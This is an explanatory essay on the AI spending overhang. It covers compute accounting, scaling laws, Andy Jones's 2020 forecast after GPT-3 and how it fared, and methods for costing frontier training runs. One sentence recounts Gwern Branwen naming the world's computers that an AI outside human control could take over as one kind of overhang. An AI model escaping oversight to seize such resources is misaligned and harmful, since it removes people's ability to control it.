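# The AI spending overhang: how much more money could go into training frontier models

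## What a spending overhang is

A spending overhang is the gap between the cost of the largest AI training run so far and what some firm or government could pay for one now. Forecasters of AI progress care about this gap because it affects how suddenly a much larger model could appear. The idea goes back to July 2020, when the researcher Andy Jones compared the cost of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 with the budgets of the big technology firms. He put the cost of the training computation at about $5 million and the labour at perhaps another $10 million. Three of the firms together spent about $100 billion a year on research and capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Jones concluded that one of them could have a far larger model soon after deciding to pay for it.

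### From dollars to capability

Frontier models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's weights, or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred independent experts, explains that during training an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes on its examples. A training run is the computation that produces the weights. Developers carry out many training runs to develop one product, including runs for small-scale experiments and for models they never release. The "final run" produces the released model.

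Researchers measure the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic operations. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, which computers use to represent real numbers. Because the counts are so large, many papers use a bigger unit, the petaFLOP/s-day. It is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

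GPT-3 makes a good worked example, since *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, sets out the sum. For every token (a word or piece of a word) that passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so two FLOP. Learning from the token requires a further pass backwards through the network at about twice that cost, which brings the total to six. GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

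$$6 \times (1.746 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.14 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is about 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days.

When a developer publishes too little for outsiders to count a training run's operations, they can estimate its compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the days of training and the utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed the chips reach in practice. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* applied both methods to AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that trained for five to six days on two graphics cards. The hardware method gave 0.0058 petaFLOP/s-days, and counting operations gave 0.0054. GPT-3's training run, eight years after AlexNet's, used more than 600,000 times as much compute.

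Money enters through the price of chip time. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into dollars like this:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

For one common Nvidia chip, they assume a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, utilisation of 15 to 35% in the main phase of training, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, training GPT-3 would take about 350,000 chip-hours and cost about $700,000. Across the full ranges, the cost could be anywhere from $0.4 million to $1.8 million. So the amount of compute (computation, or the chips that supply it) that a sum of money buys depends on the date, and even for a given date the estimate could be off by a factor of about two either way.

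The last link, from compute to capability, rests on scaling laws. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls as a power of the compute *C* that goes into training it:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where *C<sub>c</sub>* is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89, and a hundred times by about 0.79. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of the theory of deep learning, adds a floor below which the loss does not fall, and warns that the law is a local empirical model, with slopes that differ from one experimental setting to another.

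Loss is also an imperfect guide to usefulness, because a developer can forecast a larger model's loss fairly well and still not know which tasks the model will be able to do. Progress also depends less on the size of the initial training run alone than it did in 2020. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since early 2025 have come increasingly from further training after the initial phase and from extra computation when the model is used.

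### The ratio and its two choices

Jones used "overhang" to mean a situation in which people have been able to build transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did) for quite some time, but nobody has because nobody has realised it is possible. Then somebody builds it, and it turns out far more capable than anyone expected.

This definition combines the existence of unused resources, an explanation of why they are unused, and a prediction of surprise. A spending overhang is only the first of these, measured in money. It exists even if a firm knows it could pay for a run a hundred times larger and decides against it. It also doesn't imply that the larger run would produce transformative AI, which depends on the scaling laws and on how valuable a lower loss turns out to be.

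The natural way to express the gap is a ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{the most that an actor could spend on one training run now}}{\text{the cost of the largest training run so far}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no overhang. A ratio is more useful than a difference because of the power law. If prices stay the same, spending *R* times as much multiplies the loss by *R* to the power −0.05 whatever the original budget, so a hundredfold gap has about the same proportional effect on loss for a ten-million-dollar model as for a billion-dollar one. But the ratio depends on what one chooses as its numerator and denominator.

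The size of the overhang depends on which measure of current spending is used as the baseline. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about 500 million dollars in 2024 on the final training runs of its released models, out of about 5 billion on all its research compute. If 100 billion dollars were available, that would be 200 times the cost of the final runs, but only 20 times the cost of all research compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that global AI capex will approach a trillion dollars a year in 2026. The 100 billion is a tenth of that, so by this measure there is no overhang. Some of the difference between these ratios comes from the two years between the figures, but most of it comes from the choice of baseline.

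The final run is the right measure for estimating how large a single model could be, since the scaling law uses that run's compute. But firms rarely do a final run without experiments. If the experiments have to grow with the run, a firm that wants a run a hundred times larger needs roughly a hundred times the research budget, and the research budget is then the safer figure. A firm that can learn from a competitor what works can skip some of this exploration. Total AI investment is useful for judging whether the economy can keep building data centres at the present rate, but it includes many chips that aren't used for training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference, which is running finished models for users.

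Current spending also changes quickly, so an estimate of the overhang means little without a date. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about 5 billion dollars in 2024 to a projected 9 billion in 2025. The company has committed to about 50 billion dollars for compute of all kinds in 2026.

The choice of whose money to count in the numerator matters even more. In its 2018 analysis, OpenAI observed that the largest training runs used hardware worth single-digit millions of dollars, while the world's total hardware budget was a trillion dollars a year, between a hundred thousand and a million times as much. That ratio is a fair description of how far spending was from its absolute limit, but a poor measure of what anyone could spend, because nobody controls the world's hardware budget. A single firm's board can decide to spend the firm's money. Rival firms would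 first have to agree to pool theirs, and a state can tax and borrow but needs a political decision to do so.

The same problem comes up inside a firm. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who argued early for the importance of scale, described GPT-3 as having used up the overhang that a small industrial research budget could reach. He thought far more progress was possible, but only with vastly larger budgets, and that almost nobody who controlled such budgets believed in scaling strongly enough to commit them. "Could spend" can therefore mean that the firm has the cash or, in a stronger sense, that somebody who believes in the project can release it. Estimates of the overhang nearly always use the weaker sense, which makes them larger.

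Without further qualification, the term means one final run below the line, and one firm or one state above it.

### Hardware, running costs and headroom

Writers on AI also use "overhang" in several other senses. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a short post, reports that a plurality of the friends its author asked took "hardware overhang" to mean that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author thinks this concept is useless because arbitrarily good methods would need very little hardware, so the claim means nothing until someone specifies the methods. The post suggests instead that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. This is close to a spending overhang, but it leaves open whether money or something else determines how fast training runs grow.

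AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term in its established sense, for a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist by the time somebody develops the software. Once one such system exists, many more soon follow. If the software comes first, while the hardware to run it is still expensive, powerful systems stay rare for a while. *Computing Overhang*, an encyclopaedia entry, describes a related situation in which new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did.

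In these cases the machines exist but the knowledge is missing. With a spending overhang, people know how to build the AI, at least in outline, but nobody has decided to pay for it, and doing so may require machines that no factory has made yet. A world full of idle processors where nobody knows how to build a capable AI has a hardware overhang but little or no spending overhang.

Money and ideas can also substitute for each other, up to a point. A commenter on *Taboo “compute overhang”* described two ways the world might already be in an overhang before anyone has built human-level AI. In the first, current algorithms are good enough, given a scaling effort smaller than a Manhattan Project. In the second, the same effort would be enough only after someone finds important missing insights. Jones was worried about spending on methods that already worked. We can't determine from an estimate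 of spending capacity whether the missing insights exist.

Another source of confusion is the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it, which Branwen called the "neural net overhang" and put at a factor of millions. GPT-3's figures support his estimate. Running the model takes two FLOP per parameter per token, whereas training took six for each of 300 billion tokens. The computation used in training could therefore run the model on 900 billion tokens, three times as many as it was trained on. The gap is somewhat smaller in chip-hours, because chips usually reach a lower utilisation when running a model than when training one. With about a billion users, OpenAI's low cost per page still added up to as much as it spent on research in 2025.

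The cost of running a finished model depends on the model, not on how much money its maker had left. However, Branwen pointed out that anyone with the hardware to train a powerful model necessarily has the hardware to run thousands of copies of it. A firm that used up a spending overhang on one enormous training run would therefore create a hardware overhang, in AI Impacts' sense, as soon as the run finished.

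He distinguished the research-budget gap from several others: the steady fall in the cost of computing, the savings from compressing a large model into a small one, and the computers worldwide that an AI outside human control could take over. He thought the research-budget gap was the binding one for now, and expected the others to matter later, after many of them had grown.

Compute headroom is the share of the world's existing AI compute that the leading laboratories do not yet use and could take over. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it was more than half at the end of 2025. Headroom can run out while the spending overhang remains large. The laboratories would then have to buy new chips, and could expand only as fast as the industry produces them.

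### Cash without chips, chips without cash

A firm might have 50 billion dollars in the bank in a year when chipmakers have sold everything they can make. If the firm couldn't buy chips at any price, it could spend nothing extra on a training run now, and by the definition its overhang would be zero until deliveries resumed. Usually, though, a shortage means that no chips are available at the current price, and a firm with enough cash can outbid another buyer.

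The 2026 market looked much like this. Epoch AI describes tight supply and a rise of about 30% in the hourly price of AI chips. Anthropic nevertheless agreed to rent capacity from a competitor, xAI, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal covered all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and part of a second site. A high enough offer brought existing chips onto the market, possibly at a large premium.

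The shortage makes the overhang smaller in compute than in dollars. If a firm can spend *R* times the cost of the largest run, and its buying multiplies the price of chip time by *p*, it gets *R*/*p* times the compute. If *R* is 100, the firm gets 77 times the compute after a 30% price rise and 50 times after a doubling. The gap widens when several firms bid at once, because in the short run they are mostly moving the same chips around among themselves. The ratio at today's prices is therefore an upper bound on the growth in compute that the money could buy immediately.

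Epoch AI estimates that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100s at the end of 2025, though some may not have been in operation yet. By outside estimates, roughly half of Meta's AI chips in the middle of that year were used for recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements a user sees. Meta could use those chips for training instead, without buying any more.

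Meta's ability to move existing chips to training is headroom, but it is not a hardware overhang, because Meta already knows how to train a language model. Whether it is also part of the spending overhang depends on what counts as spending. On a cash basis it is not, because Meta has already paid for the chips. But a chip cannot train a model and rank advertisements at the same time, and the revenue Meta gives up is a real cost. At two dollars per chip-hour, a year's use of half of Meta's fleet would be worth about 20 billion dollars. That estimate is crude, but the amount is too large to leave out. OpenAI noted in 2018 that companies could either repurpose chips from running models or buy much larger fleets for training.

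It makes sense, then, to include diverted chips in what a firm could spend, at the value of the work they would otherwise do. But an estimate that adds a firm's past capex to the value of its existing fleet counts the same chips twice, because last year's capex paid for chips that can be diverted this year.

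## The 2020 argument from GPT-3 and how its forecast fared

People were comparing the cost of training runs with the budgets of large organisations at least two years before GPT-3. At first they wanted to know when training runs would have to stop growing. In July 2020 Jones used the same comparison to argue that their growth was about to speed up.

### The comparison before GPT-3

The AlexNet figures above come from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which covers the largest training runs from 2012 onwards. OpenAI found that the compute used in these runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown roughly tenfold each year. The largest run used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet and produced AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Better chips account for some of this growth, but OpenAI attributed most of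 it to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

Two months later Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out how long anyone could go on paying. He used a doubling time of 3.5 months, the figure OpenAI first gave, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quotes. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million including earlier experiments, with the final run at perhaps $3 million. The price of computation was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. The time left before cost reaches a budget limit is then

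$$t = T_{10} \times \log_{10}\left(\frac{B}{C}\right)$$

where *T*<sub>10</sub> is the time in which costs rise tenfold, *B* is the most that anyone could pay and *C* is the current cost. For a private firm Carey set *B* at $20 billion, about what Amazon or Google spent on research and development in a year. That is 2,000 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero, or 3.3 tenfold rises, so firms could keep up for about 3.5 to 4.5 years. The United States government could spend $200 billion if it gave the project 1% of GDP, as it had done with the Manhattan Project, and could keep up for 5 to 6 years. (One of Carey's footnotes takes 0.97 years per tenfold rise as 0.97 tenfold rises per year. With that corrected, both limits arrive three to six months sooner.)

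Carey meant these as upper bounds and noted that the trend might end earlier if AI research proved less economically useful. The trend had already stalled. According to Epoch AI, AlphaGo Zero and its sibling AlphaGo Master used more than ten times the compute of any earlier model, and nobody published another run of similar size until 2020. Epoch AI later left both programs out of its trend line, because most of their compute went into simulating games and because including them makes growth look faster before 2017 and slower afterwards. AI Impacts considered the steep rise in compute in the 2018 trend weak evidence that far more capable systems are close, because spending on drug development has also grown exponentially while the output of new drugs has stayed steady.

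Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* argued in May 2020 that GPT-3 was expensive for a machine-learning project but cheap by the standards of science, business, the military or government. GPT-3 cost about 0.01% as much as the Manhattan Project, he wrote, and a model 100 times larger might need up to 1%. GPT-3 had also used only twice the compute of AlphaGo Zero. If the 2018 trend had held for the two and a half years between them, GPT-3 would have used several hundred times as much. Branwen expected further scaling, perhaps by 100 to 1,000 times, but he thought GPT-3 was unlikely to make many organisations change their approach to research, let alone start an arms race.

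### The argument of July 2020

Jones expected exactly such a race. His reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. GPT-3 was cheap, at about $15 million including $5 million for compute.
2. Some firms had vastly more to spend. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each put about $20 billion a year into research and development and another $20 billion into capex. The sum is $120 billion, which Jones rounded to $100 billion.
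3. GPT-3 had obvious and immediate economic value, so executives would stop treating language models as speculative research and start asking how soon they could make a profit.
4. Larger models would go on getting better.

A firm could therefore plausibly spend $1 billion or more straight away on a model 100 times larger. Jones expected GPT-3 to set off such projects at Google, Facebook and similar firms, with "timelines measured in months". He considered other possible obstacles, such as training data and chip supply, but did not change his conclusion.

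The first two premises were sound, and the argument does not depend on pooling the three firms' money, because a billion dollars was 2.5% of what any one of them spent in a year. Jones mentioned that Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology much further from the market. One reader objected that $5 million covers a single training run, but researchers usually train a model many times with different settings. Branwen replied that OpenAI seemed to have trained the full-size GPT-3 only once. When the company found that some test questions had leaked into the training data, it decided that a second run would cost too much.

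The third premise was much weaker. When readers asked what GPT-3 was good for commercially, the answers were mostly demonstrations. One reader wondered what Google would do with it, and Branwen suggested that better representations of text could be worth billions in search and advertising. Another asked whether Google might be right to hold back, since competitors would soon catch up with whoever paid for the first large model. Jones put the chance of that at 30% or more, but argued that a 70% chance of being first with a trillion-dollar technology easily justified a billion-dollar stake. On those numbers, the firm would break even if it captured about 0.14% of the trillion. This is a strong case for investing, but the forecast would hold only if the people in charge of the budgets also accepted that case within months.

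### What a billion dollars would have bought

Jones priced computation by the petaFLOP/s-day, of which GPT-3 had used about 3,640. He started from the V100, the Nvidia data-centre chip of the time, at $10,000 apiece and a speed of 30 teraFLOP/s (3 × 10¹³ operations a second). A petaFLOP/s then takes 33 chips, which cost $333,000. If the buyer writes them off over a year, a day's use comes to

$$\frac{\$333{,}000}{365} \approx \$913$$

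or about $1,000 in round figures.

At $913, GPT-3 would cost $3.3 million, less than Jones's figure of $5 million. Jones assumed about 500 chip-years, but at 30 teraFLOP/s the run would need only about 330. His $5 million is closer to Li's estimate in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, an overview for the cloud company Lambda. Li assumed 28 teraFLOP/s and a rental price of $1.50 an hour, which gave 355 chip-years and $4.6 million. At that rate, renting a V100 for a year cost about $13,000, more than Jones's price for buying one.

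Jones based his lower bound on a gaming card, the RTX 2080 Ti, with a price of $1,000 and a speed of 125 teraFLOP/s. Eight of these make a petaFLOP/s for $8,000, or $22 a day, which he gave as $25. GPT-3 would then have cost about $90,000. Of the fortyfold saving, a factor of ten comes from the card's price and a factor of four from its speed. The higher speed relies on tensor cores, circuits designed for the matrix multiplications used in neural networks, which Jones had left out of his V100 figure. Li left them out too, because the V100's tensor cores are rated at 112 teraFLOP/s but in practice usually sped up image models by less than two times, and language models by at most four. The $25 also leaves out servers, networking and electricity. Jones suspected that something stopped developers from reaching that price, because otherwise GPT-3 would have appeared much sooner.

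At the higher of these two prices, $1,000 per petaFLOP/s-day, $1 billion buys a million petaFLOP/s-days, or 275 times GPT-3's training compute, while at $25 it buys 40 million, or 11,000 times. Jones's summary equated $1 billion with both a model 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 and one zettaFLOP/s-day, but a zettaFLOP/s-day is a million petaFLOP/s-days, which is only 275 times GPT-3. A thousandfold increase for $1 billion needs a price of about $275 per petaFLOP/s-day, well inside his range. The claim that 100 times GPT-3 was affordable holds at every price he considered, since even at Li's rental rate it would have cost about $460 million.

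### From a billion dollars to a trillion

Jones called the rest of his argument theorycrafting. He thought it plausible that a model 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 would be plainly better than humans at a wide range of economic activities. If it was, investors would pay for still larger models until the biggest cost a substantial fraction of world GDP. In theory, that left room to scale by another factor of 1,000, up to $1 trillion for a single model.

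He did not think that markets as they stood could raise such a sum, because no patent protects a trained model as patents protect a drug, and competition between similar models would drive profits towards zero. But transformative AI might create companies worth $100 trillion, or states might take over the funding. He noted that the Apollo programme took a share of GDP that would be worth about $1 trillion today. By Carey's figures, NASA's budget peaked at around 0.5% of GDP, which would be a little over $100 billion a year in the American economy of 2020, so $1 trillion would cover about a decade of Apollo at its peak. Carey's ceiling for a government experiment is $200 billion, a fifth of that total.

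Jones also considered a more extreme case, in which the model could design better algorithms and hardware and the economy might then double in four years. If the thousandfold model did not obviously challenge human abilities, he expected progress to fall back to the pace of ordinary hardware improvement in the 2010s.

Only the first billion is a spending overhang as defined above, because several firms had that much to spend in 2020. Nobody had a trillion dollars for one model, and the money would have to come from profits or political decisions that the first step had not yet produced. Someone could therefore accept that the overhang was real and still reject everything Jones thought might follow from it.

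### How long the hundredfold rise took

By the spring of 2021 no such project had appeared. Google had published a model with many times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it used only a small part of them for any given token, so it needed far less than 100 times the compute. Nine months after Jones made his argument, a reader asked whether he had changed his mind. Jones called the argument "shrill" and regretted not having made more concrete predictions. He now thought a hundredfold increase within 18 months very unlikely, though he still saw a substantial chance of a tenfold one. GPT-3 had changed his views so much that he reoriented his career towards AI safety, and he had assumed others would react similarly, but he knew of nobody else who had done the same. He still believed that AI projects could have vastly larger budgets, but now thought it much harder to persuade the people who controlled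 the money.

Even the tenfold increase came slowly. Google's PaLM, which appeared in April 2022, had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. By the same formula used for GPT-3, its training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or eight times as much as GPT-3's.

Epoch AI has estimated the compute used in the larger runs, though it sometimes has to infer this from a model's scores on standard tests. The multiples below are relative to GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

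| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | Precision of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 67 | Low |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 160 | Low |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 120 | High |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1,500 | High |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,600 | Relies on vague company statements |

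On central estimates, Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 Ultra was the first model to exceed 100 times GPT-3's training compute. *Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch AI's database, dates it to 6 December 2023, a little over 40 months after Jones wrote. But Gemini fell short if its estimate is too high by a factor of 1.6, and GPT-4 passed the threshold first if its own estimate is too low by a factor of 1.5. Errors of this size are common. Epoch AI's method of inferring compute from test scores was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tried it on models whose compute it knew. The first model with a high-precision estimate above the threshold is Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which came four years after the forecast. The hundredfold rise therefore took between 32 and 48 months.

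"Measured in months" is imprecise, but Jones later said he meant 18 months at most. A hundredfold rise is 6.6 doublings, which would take 23 months at the average pace OpenAI found for 2012 to 2018, so Jones was in effect predicting somewhat faster growth. Compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, with a plausible range of four to six. At five times a year, a hundredfold rise takes 34 months, which would be the spring of 2023 if counted from GPT-3's release. The large models arrived about when this steady trend would predict, and the record shows no sudden jump of the kind Jones had feared.

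As of September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Developers now publish so little that larger runs may exist. Informal guesses for the biggest models of 2026, based on the data centres their makers had available, are around 10²⁷ FLOP, about 3,000 times the compute used to train GPT-3.

### More money and cheaper compute

The rise to 1,600 times GPT-3 overstates the growth in spending, because a dollar bought much more computation in 2025 than in 2020. In its estimate of the resources behind Grok 4, Epoch AI arrives at 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip and a cost of $490 million, about $2 an hour. With Li's estimate of $4.6 million for GPT-3, the rise splits into two factors:

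$$\underbrace{1{,}600}_{\text{compute}} \approx \underbrace{107}_{\text{spending}} \times \underbrace{15}_{\text{compute per dollar}}$$

On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for a little under two thirds of the increase. An hour on an H100 cost about a third more than Li's hour on a V100 but did about 20 times as much work. The V100's speed is the weak point in this comparison, because Li assumed a figure and did not measure the speed OpenAI got. If the tensor cores helped GPT-3 more than Li allowed, the run cost less than $4.6 million and spending accounts for a larger part of the increase.

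The split between spending and compute per dollar is less certain for GPT-4. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's database to track the cost of the most expensive training run to date, and finds that it has grown about tenfold since GPT-4. If Grok 4 holds that record, GPT-4 cost roughly $50 million. The 67-fold increase in training compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would then come from about 11 times the spending and 6 times the compute per dollar. Between GPT-4 and Grok 4, by the same estimate, spending rose tenfold and compute per dollar only about 2.4 times, so spending accounted for a larger share of the growth in compute.

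Longer trends are similar. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* shows spending on large training runs growing 2.4-fold a year. Compute has grown fivefold a year, so cheaper computation accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.1, and spending accounts for slightly more than half of the total growth. Epoch AI also attributes about 40% of the growth in compute to the use of more chips, or 48% for the five largest models at any time. A separate Epoch AI analysis attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs. Developers pay for both, since more chips and longer runs both use more chip-hours.

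The hundredfold increase took even longer in dollars than in compute. At Li's prices, a model 100 times the size of GPT-3 would have cost about $460 million in 2020. A developer first spent roughly that much on a run in 2025, five years after Jones had thought it possible, and by then the money bought 16 times as much computation as in 2020. Jones was right that training runs could absorb far more money, and if anything he overestimated what a thousandfold increase would cost. He expected a run of Grok 4's scale to cost $1 billion or more, but xAI spent about half of that because computation was cheaper by the time it trained the model. Carey's ceiling was even further off. On the old trend, private firms would have been paying $20 billion for a single experiment by about 2022, about 40 times the cost of Grok 4.

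Grok 3 and Grok 4 also passed the thousandfold mark that Jones had set as the condition for his second step. At that scale, compute was a poor guide to which model would be best. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and some observers suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that its competitors had found through experiments. Investment has grown towards the trillion dollars that Jones named only if one counts the whole industry's yearly capex, since the most expensive known training run cost less than $1 billion.

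## What a frontier training run costs

The figures of $4.6 million for GPT-3 and $490 million for Grok 4 both come to between one and two dollars per chip-hour, roughly what a developer would pay to rent the chips. But xAI mostly uses its own data centres. It paid a much larger sum before the run began, and it still had the chips when the run ended. Researchers use four measures of cost:

- The amortised cost of the final run is the part of the hardware's value that the run uses up, plus the electricity.
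- The cloud rental price is what the same number of chip-hours would cost from a cloud provider.
- The acquisition cost is the up-front price of all the chips, servers and networking equipment that the run needs.
- The total development cost covers hardware and electricity for experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning as well as the final run, and adds the pay of the research staff.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimate that GPT-4 had an amortised cost of about $40 million and that its hardware cost about $800 million to acquire. The amortised cost is the relevant figure for a firm that already has the chips and has other uses for them. A firm without chips must raise the larger sum or rent a cluster of that size.

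Estimates of a spending overhang can differ by a factor of twenty depending on how training cost is measured. With $8 billion, a firm could buy ten clusters like the one used to train GPT-4, or cover the hardware depreciation and electricity for 200 such training runs. Capex pays for hardware outright, so acquisition cost is the fair comparison for a capex budget.

### From $800 million to $40 million

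Cottier and colleagues started from a database of 796 notable machine-learning models. They kept the 276 that appeared between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and had a training compute estimate. From these they chose the 41 that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive models when they were released. To price the hardware, they collected 142 historical prices for 24 kinds of chip, 52 for purchase and 90 for rental.

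The acquisition cost is the price of a chip plus its share of the server and network around it. A complete Nvidia server cost on average 1.64 times as much as the chips inside it, and the network that links the servers adds about 23%. A $15,000 chip therefore costs about $30,000 once it is part of a working cluster. This figure excludes the data-centre building and the interest on any loan.

To get from there to an amortised cost, Cottier and colleagues assumed that hardware loses value only because newer hardware is better. Computing speed per dollar was growing by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.38-fold, so a machine is worth about 72% of its purchase price after one year. The value that a run uses up is then

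$$\text{amortised hardware cost} \approx \frac{P}{10^{0.14a}} \times \frac{H}{8760} \times 0.14 \ln 10$$

where *P* is the acquisition cost per chip, *a* is the hardware's age in years when training starts, *H* is the number of chip-hours and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The first factor is what a chip is worth at the start of the run. The second converts chip-hours to chip-years, and the third, about 0.322, is the rate at which a chip loses value.

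One can reconstruct the GPT-4 figure by assuming that OpenAI used Nvidia's A100 chip, which sold for about $15,000 in 2020. With a server and network around it, each chip cost about $30,600, so $800 million buys about 26,000 of them. If the chips reached a third of their peak speed of 312 teraFLOP/s, GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP took 56 million chip-hours, or three months on 26,000 chips. OpenAI finished training in August 2022, so it would have started in May, about 1.75 years after buyers could first get the chip:

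$$\frac{\$30{,}600}{1.76} \times \frac{56{,}000{,}000}{8760} \times 0.322 \approx \$36\ \text{million}$$

Electricity averages 9% of the combined hardware and energy cost across the models in the study. Adding it brings the total to about $40 million.

The gap is twentyfold because the hardware had lost 43% of its purchase price before training began, and the three-month run used up only about 8% of what remained. The calculation assigns the first loss to the chips' earlier uses and the remaining value to their later ones. If OpenAI had bought the cluster new for this one run and could neither reuse nor sell it, the hardware cost would have been the full $800 million. The gap also depends on how quickly the developer wants to finish, because spreading the same number of chip-hours over six months would require half as many chips and halve the cluster's purchase price.

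Cottier and colleagues consider their amortised cost estimates accurate to within a factor of three or four for models trained on Nvidia-type chips, which puts GPT-4 somewhere between $12 million and $160 million. The acquisition cost estimates are accurate to within a factor of two. The depreciation rate has a modest effect on the amortised costs. A rate of 0.10 orders of magnitude a year lowers them by 15% on average, and 0.18 raises them by 10%. Faster depreciation makes each chip worth less at the start of training but increases the share of its value that the run uses up, so the two effects partly cancel.

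The estimates for two models can be checked against the developers' own figures. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, its attempt to replicate GPT-3, records 793.5 hours of training at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The amortised method gives $0.7 million and the rental method $1.5 million, so both are too low. The final training run for BLOOM, a multilingual model of similar size, used 37% of the project's energy. The same share of the project's money would be about $1.2 million, between the amortised estimate of $0.8 million and the rental estimate of $2 million.

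The depreciation rule probably fits 2026 badly. Under the rule, a chip loses value each year, but hourly rental prices have risen by about 30% this year. A firm that trains on its own chips therefore gives up more rental income than the formula includes.

### Renting and owning

Cost estimates based on rental prices are, on average, about twice as high as those based on amortisation. For GPT-4, that would mean about $80 million. Part of the difference is the cloud provider's profit, and part depends on which rental price is used. Cottier and colleagues requested quotes from several providers and found that real prices can be well below the listed ones, so by default they used the rate for a three-year commitment.

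Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year ones (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, about half of that quarter's compute bill. A developer that wants to do a much larger training run soon would have to buy compute at the higher price.

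Google faces a different price again because it designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. Cottier and colleagues put the amortised cost of Gemini Ultra at $30 million, less than GPT-4's, even though Gemini used more than twice the compute by Epoch AI's central estimate. They estimate that a TPU costs Google about $5,000, compared with around $10,000 to $12,000 for an Nvidia chip of equal performance. Google doesn't sell TPUs, so the $5,000 figure averages a guess at the manufacturing cost with the price of the equivalent Nvidia chip. If it is roughly right, a given budget buys about twice as much computing power at Google as at a firm that has to buy from Nvidia.

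### Experiments and staff

OpenAI trained several smaller versions of GPT-3, which added at least 14% to the compute of the main run, not counting any failures or other experiments. The developers of OPT-175B estimated their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run, and BLOOM's smaller models took more compute than the final one. Cottier and colleagues concluded from such cases that development as a whole takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, with a median of 2.2.

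"The rising costs of training frontier AI models" estimates staff costs for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. It multiplies the number of people credited on each model by the fraction of their time they spent on it and by their pay, with medians of 20% and $330,000 a year for most of the models. Staff made up 29–49% of total development cost, computing hardware 47–64%, and energy 2–6%. The 49% figure is for Gemini Ultra, which has 941 credited contributors, and is probably too high for a typical frontier model. Equity makes up much of the pay, and excluding it lowers the staff share to 19–33%.

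For GPT-3, the study gives 25 contributors and $4 million of amortised hardware over the whole development. If hardware was between 47% and 64% of the total, GPT-3 cost between $6 million and $9 million to develop. The $10 million often quoted for GPT-3 is therefore about right for total development, but much too high for the final run. Dividing $4 million by the median factor of 2.2 gives an amortised cost of about $1.8 million for the final run. Applying the amortisation formula to Li's estimate of 355 chip-years gives $1.6 million before electricity.

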